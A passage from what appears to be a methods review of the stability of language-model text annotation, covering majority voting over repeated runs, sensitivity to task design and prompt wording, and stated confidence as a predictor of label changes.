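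Adding votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two labels and a single-run accuracy of 75%. The model is right 90% of the time on 70% of the items and 40% of the time on the other 30%.

| Runs in the vote | Items with q = 90% | Items with q = 40% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
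| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 25 | 100% | 15.4% | 74.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

As the number of votes grows, accuracy on the easy items rises quickly and soon levels off, while accuracy on items that a single run classifies correctly slightly less than half the time keeps falling for much longer. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and eventually falls below that of a single run.

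Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as votes are added. In another of Liu's examples, the model is always right on 58% of the items, half of the rest have a q of 20%, and the other half have a q of 60%. Accuracy starts at 75%, dips below 74% with five votes, and does not pass its starting value until there are 17 votes. If the model is either always right or always wrong on each item, voting does not change accuracy.

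A small trial vote therefore cannot show how accurate a larger one would be. Liu proves that labelled data with k runs per item determine the accuracy of votes over up to k runs, but in general not over more. Five runs per item are enough to measure the accuracy of three-run and five-run votes, but extrapolating to 25 runs requires an assumption about how many items the model classifies correctly about half the time.

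In Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, newer models show both gains and losses. The models decided whether a long AI-written report or a record of an AI agent's programming work met one stated requirement, and human annotators supplied the true labels. Six models judged a fifth of the data nine times at temperature 1. These are some of the changes in score on the programming records, compared with a single run:

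| Runs in the vote | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

On the reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points from majority voting. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes, which gave most of the benefit.

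The paper explains GPT-OSS-120B's decline in accuracy by dividing the requirements into two groups. More than half of the nine runs were right on 80.2% of the requirements, and fewer than half were right on the other 19.8%. Accuracy in the second group fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0% with nine. The 0% is true by definition, because the requirements were grouped by the results of those same nine runs.

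Judging by the group figures, the share of correct labels also barely changed between seven and nine votes, from 80.4% to 80.2%, although the score fell by 2.3 points. The score is a balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases and to each of four categories. With about 170 requirements, and only about 20 in each of the two smallest categories, a few labels can change the score a lot. The pattern fits Liu's theory, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how many labels voting made wrong.

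### Harm to individual items

A rising total can hide many items on which voting does harm. Bahuguna measured this on the 198 graduate-level science questions described earlier, comparing a 64-run vote with a single run:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run accuracy | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-run vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
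| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, but one that it answers correctly 40% of the time can gain 60 if no wrong answer is as common. These questions were very hard for the two models, so voting would lower accuracy on a smaller share of questions in a task where single-run accuracy is high.

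Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of votes for each question would raise Qwen's accuracy 10 to 12 points above that of a single run, but it is hard to know which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer when at least 75% of the first eight runs agreed and voting over 64 runs otherwise. Qwen's accuracy with this method was 36.8%, practically the same as when always voting over 64. The method averaged about 40 runs per question, which lowered the cost but did not prevent voting from harming accuracy. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

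*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise finds that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. Overall accuracy rises because easy questions are more common. Some of this pattern follows from defining difficulty by single-run accuracy, since with two labels, voting must lower accuracy on every item that a single run usually gets wrong.

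When a model is already stable, a majority vote changes its accuracy little in either direction. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested three-run votes on decisions about legal documents. On 30 decisions with identical prompts, voting changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, which does not establish a benefit.

### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, q no longer determines vote accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how the wrong votes are split among labels. Suppose a run is right 40% of the time. If all the wrong runs give the same label, a three-run vote is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote over unlimited runs is always wrong. If the wrong runs split evenly between two labels, at 30% of all runs each, a three-run vote is right 42.4% of the time, and a vote over unlimited runs is always right.

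Whether a majority vote raises accuracy depends on the true label's share minus the most common wrong label's share, shown in the last column of the vote margin table. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* proves that when this difference is negative, the chance that the vote is right falls to zero exponentially fast as runs are added. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the resulting limit on vote accuracy the "modal ceiling", which is the share of items whose most probable label is correct and can't be raised by adding runs.

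With more than two labels, the lower limit and the "more than twice" rule from Liu's two-run method remain valid, because the true label must win if more than half of the runs are right. The upper limit no longer holds, because the true label can win with less than half of the votes when the wrong votes are split. For three votes with random tie-breaking, the change in accuracy still cannot exceed half the disagreement rate, provided that "disagreement" counts pairs with one right and one wrong run but not pairs with two different wrong labels.

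Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* how much information researchers lose when they record only whether each run was right. Suppose 8 of 20 stored answers are right and a vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. Vote accuracy is 20.5% if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% if they are all different. A short list of labels narrows this range, and with two labels and an odd number of valid votes, only one value is possible. If researchers keep the label from every run, they can calculate the exact average accuracy over all possible sets of nine.

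Combining labels before a vote can also change the result. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove that merging wrong answers can never help the right answer win. In their example, a run is right 30% of the time and gives no valid answer 10% of the time. A 16-run vote is right 7.4% of the time if the remaining 60% all goes to one wrong answer, but 88.7% of the time if that 60% is spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

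The same effect occurs in classification tasks, although they have fewer labels. In item 5, treating B and C as one label would lower the accuracy of a three-run vote from 70% to 65%. However, the proof covers only merging wrong labels with each other. Suppose the runs divide 40% "complaint", 30% "question about price" and 30% "question about delivery", and the researcher only needs to separate complaints from questions. A vote on the detailed labels favours "complaint", but merging the two question labels first gives "question" 60% of the runs. If the text is a question, merging first gives the correct label. Researchers who plan to merge categories should compare merging before and after the vote on items with known labels.

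## Stability across prompts and task designs

*Design sensitivity* is how much a model's labels change when another reasonable prompt, format or task structure replaces the original one. Repeated runs cannot measure it because they keep the prompt fixed. A model might label a review a "complaint" in all ten runs with one researcher's prompt and a "question" in all ten with a colleague's, and both researchers would measure perfect stability even though their labels disagree.

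The same formulas work across prompts. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), for example, calculates pairwise agreement over variations of a prompt. This is the chance that two different prompts give the same label, which differs from the chance that one prompt gives the same label twice. Applied across models, the formulas measure how much the labels depend on the choice of model.

Labels from two prompts can also differ because of ordinary variation between runs. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of label j under the two prompts, then

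chance that the labels differ = average of the two label variances + ½ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

Labels from two prompts can differ because of variation between runs or because of the change of prompt. Repeated runs of each prompt measure the first source. Suppose one prompt labels an item A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, while another labels it A in 20% and B in 80%. Two runs of the first prompt disagree 48% of the time and two runs of the second disagree 32% of the time, an average of 40%. A run of the first prompt and a run of the second disagree 56% of the time, so the change of prompt adds only 16 percentage points.

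Comparisons between models can reverse if the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun aren't subtracted. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), replacing the labelled examples in the prompt changed 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 14.4% of GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4 seems about twice as sensitive to the examples. But rerunning the original prompt also changed 1.5% to 2% of Sonnet's answers and 11% to 12% of GPT-5.4's. Subtracting these changes leaves about 5 percentage points for Sonnet and about 3 for GPT-5.4, if variation between runs is similar for every set of examples.

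### Twelve designs for one task

Reiter and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison of runs and designs. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, but the researchers varied three features of the task:

- The model labelled offensive language first, hate speech first, or each in a separate request.
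- It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave labels alone or added a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

Combining these options gives 12 designs, and each model ran each design three times at temperature 1. A researcher could defend any of the 12. Batching, for instance, cuts the cost by about 76%.

The median kappa was 0.91 between runs, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority label of human annotators. The comparison between designs used majority labels over three runs, which removes some of the variation between runs, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is mostly due to the designs.

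| Model | Mean kappa between runs | Mean kappa between designs | Mean kappa with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Stability between runs was a poor guide to stability between designs, except for the very unstable Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral Large 3 was much more stable than Llama 3.1 70B between runs but less stable between designs.

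### The effect on estimated totals

Many researchers use labels to estimate how common something is. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the estimated share of tweets with hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. To find out where such differences come from, Reiter and colleagues modelled each estimate as a sum:

estimate = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the design + effect of this design on this model + variation between runs

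They calculated the variance of each part and added the variance from having only 3,000 tweets. The task-design variance combines the third and fourth terms on the right, because a researcher who picks a design gets both its average effect and its particular effect on the chosen model. The table shows how the 95% interval widens, in percentage points, as each source of variance is added.

| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
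|---|---|---|
| Sample of tweets only | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Plus variation between runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

For offensive language, the standard deviation is 0.75 points for the sample of tweets, 0.36 for runs and 5.6 for task design. Variances add, so the first two combine to √(0.75² + 0.36²) = 0.83, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.6 points (1.96 × 0.83). Including task design raises the standard deviation to 5.67 and widens the interval to ±11.1 points. Run-to-run variation contributes little partly because changes in individual labels cancel out over 3,000 tweets, whereas a change in task design tends to shift many labels in the same direction.

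Much of the design variance, however, comes from one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. Batching lowered the share of tweets it labelled offensive by 20 points, compared with 5.9 points on average across models and no more than 6 for any other model. By a rough calculation from the published effects, which ignores interactions between the three features, this model accounts for about two thirds of the design variance for offensive language. Without it, the interval would shrink from ±11.1 points to about ±6, which is still roughly four times as wide as the interval that allows only for variation from the sample and the runs.

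Researchers also can't safely use the average effects as corrections. Asking for confidence lowered the share labelled as hate speech by 1.0 point on average, but without Llama 3.1 8B the average was an increase of 0.9 points. Batching raised that share in three models and lowered it in four. A researcher therefore has to test the specific model and designs being used.

People are sensitive to task design too. In an earlier experiment, human annotators labelled the same tweets using five versions of the task. The standard deviation of the estimates across versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The abstract compares these with 5.6 and 5.7 points for the language models, but the model figures include designs that asked for confidence, which none of the human versions did. Without those designs, they fall to 4.6 and 5.1, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.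 By the same rough calculation as before, the six models other than Llama 3.1 8B would have a standard deviation of about 3 points for offensive language, close to the human figure.

Tests on people also cannot predict how a model will react. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but, when offensive language came first, raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

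### Stated confidence as a warning

A model's stated confidence might show which labels would change under another design. Reiter and colleagues tested this by grouping labels with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with how often its labels agreed with four other sources. The table gives the average gap between confidence and agreement in percentage points.

| Source compared | Offensive language | Hate speech |
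|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| The same model with another design | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| One human annotator | 21.8 | 16.3 |
| Majority of human annotators | 16.0 | 11.1 |

The researchers conclude that a model's confidence matches its rate of agreement with its own repeated outputs better than its rate of agreement with people. The table supports this, but confidence was closest to the rate of agreement between task designs, rather than between reruns of the same design. This is probably because most models agreed with their own reruns more often than their confidence implied, so the lower agreement between designs happened to be closer to the confidence scores.

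The AUROC measures how well confidence identifies tweets whose majority label changed between designs, which a small average gap does not show. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the model and category. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.93 in both categories, so low confidence was a very good sign that a tweet's label depended on the design. This is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that confidence does not solve the problem. However, the test used each tweet's average confidence, and a score from a single label would probably be less informative.

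Asking for confidence scores also changed the labels they were meant to check, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Batching lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points for identical tweets, so a rule such as "review everything below 90%" would select different tweets depending on whether they were batched. Even if the scores ranked tweets perfectly by sensitivity, they would not show how far, or in which direction, another design would move the total.

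### Changes of wording

Reiter and colleagues did not vary the wording of the definitions, but an earlier method, the prompt stability score, measures the effect of wording. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) calculate Krippendorff's alpha twice, first over repeated runs of one prompt and then over paraphrases of it. A separate program writes the paraphrases at 25 temperatures, and higher temperatures make them differ more from the original. The instruction about the output format stays the same.

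The score was tested on 12 classification tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. Across 30 runs of the same prompt, alpha was above 0.8 for most tasks. Across paraphrases, it generally fell as the wording moved further from the original, and for some tasks, such as judging the tone of news articles, it fell quickly even with close paraphrases. Some of the apparent instability arose because the model sometimes wrote a sentence such as "This text is about the environment" instead of the required code, which a better parser would have handled. Testing only 2% of the texts showed the same basic trends for most tasks and would have cut the cost from $158 to about $3.

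In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Jingyuan Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and ran them at temperature 0. In the first task, models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. In the second, models rated the truth of political claims on a six-step scale. GPT-4o mini's score, which gave partial credit for near misses, stayed between 75.5% and 77.0%.

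The agreement figures do not support Jingyuan Liu's conclusion that rewording the prompt has little effect on tasks based on factual knowledge. When only identical ratings counted as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46% to 71% of the claims. The prompts were about equally accurate overall but often gave different labels to the same claim.

Newer models also change labels when the prompt is reworded. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether work tasks were exposed to automation. Under three rewordings of the prompt, its labels matched the original ones on 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

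Faghih and colleagues ran 13 models on four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, paraphrasing the questions but keeping the instructions fixed. They graded answers as correct or incorrect, with "not attempted" as a third label on the factual tests. The table gives some of their results, where a mismatch means the label for the original wording differed from the majority label across all wordings.

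| Model and test | Change in accuracy from a majority vote over wordings | Mismatches | Questions with at least two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.0 points | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1, factual questions (SimpleQA) | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.0 points | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, word problems (GSM8K) | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |

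As with repeated runs, accuracy stayed stable even though many individual answers changed. The last column depends on the number of paraphrases, just as the unanimity rate depends on the number of runs. The researchers used deterministic settings to exclude variation between runs, but hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, so rerunning the original wording would have provided a useful baseline.

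### Whether unstable runs identify sensitive items

If the same items changed label between runs and between prompts, repeated runs could be an easy way to find items that are sensitive to prompt or task design. In the agent-skills study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, rewording the prompt changed the verdict for seven of the 11 skills that had changed on repetition, but for only 11 of the other 189 (6%). Skills that changed between runs were therefore much more likely to be sensitive to wording, but 11 of the 18 wording-sensitive skills had not changed on repetition. More runs might have identified some of them.

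Nakamura and colleagues provide indirect evidence from more models. They ran 64 prompts on seven open models, covering every combination of six optional parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, standard label wording, a description of the data and an instruction to reason step by step. For every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, label variance across prompts was significantly higher on texts the human coders disagreed on.

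In the ten repeated runs described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B were also less stable on texts the coders disagreed on, but the two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear difference. Qwen2.5-7B changed its label at least once on about 2% of texts, whether or not the coders agreed. Yet on the texts they disagreed on, two of the 64 prompts gave different labels 13% to 16% of the time. Repeated runs of this model would have missed nearly all of those texts.

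The probability margin was not a much better predictor of label changes in a small medical study. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma 4B whether patients' records supported given instructions, using one prompt and three paraphrases. Items with wider margins changed label less often, but the rank correlation was only 0.204 (p = 0.056). The study used only three paraphrases and at most 100 items, so the true relationship could be considerably stronger or absent.

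### Whether a new prompt asks a new question

One objection to all these tests is that changing the prompt changes the question, so a model can be right to give different labels. Reiter and colleagues would reply that each of their designs is a defensible way to measure the same thing. Someone who publishes the share of offensive tweets wants that figure to describe the tweets, and would not expect it to depend on whether the model read them one at a time or six at a time.

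This reply is convincing for batching, but less so for asking about offensive language and hate speech together, because the contrast may lead the model to interpret each category differently. It is weakest for the 64 prompts, a quarter of which contain neither a definition of the topic nor classification rules. Such a prompt is hard to defend as a measure of a specialised concept like "climate securitization". Including the rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 points, more than any other part of the prompt did, so some of the variation across these prompts reflects missing information.

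Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrasing program garbles some prompts at high temperatures. They advise researchers to read any paraphrase that scores below 0.8 and to worry mainly about those that keep the original meaning. They prefer automatic paraphrases because researchers who write their own could keep only the ones that make a prompt look stable.

Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human annotators agreed with the screening on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the test. On the word problems, the error rate was 7.6%, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If the errors were spread at random and all changed the meaning, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A stricter screening that added GPT-5 as a second judge reduced GPT-4.1's mismatches from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from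 2.7% to 1.4%. The researchers say their conclusions did not change, which is true of the weaker models, but the measured sensitivity of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini fell by a third to a half.

The objection therefore applies to particular variants. Researchers can answer it by choosing the variants before seeing the results and explaining why each would be acceptable as the only prompt. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two such designs on the same items with the same model, and more if a study depends on an absolute total. Comparisons between groups or periods are safer when every text gets the same design, provided the design affects them all equally.

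Sensitivity to the prompt can also indicate unclear instructions. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules for one study with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

Taking a majority vote over several prompts reduces dependence on any one of them. In Jingyuan Liu's question-sorting task, agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from about 71% between single prompts to 95% between majority votes over ten prompts. These figures probably overstate the gain, because two random sets of ten drawn from only 20 prompts share five on average. A vote also cannot correct a misreading that all the prompts produce.

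Another approach is to search for a prompt whose labels stay the same when it is paraphrased. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used a program to revise prompts, either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and stability. Including stability reduced the share of labels that changed under paraphrasing in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The largest drop was from 31% to 4%, for Llama 4 Maverick on a yes-or-no task, but accuracy also fell from 63% to 53%. A prompt that pushes a model towards the same answer for every item would score well on stability, so anyone who selects prompts this way should also check accuracy and how often each label appears.
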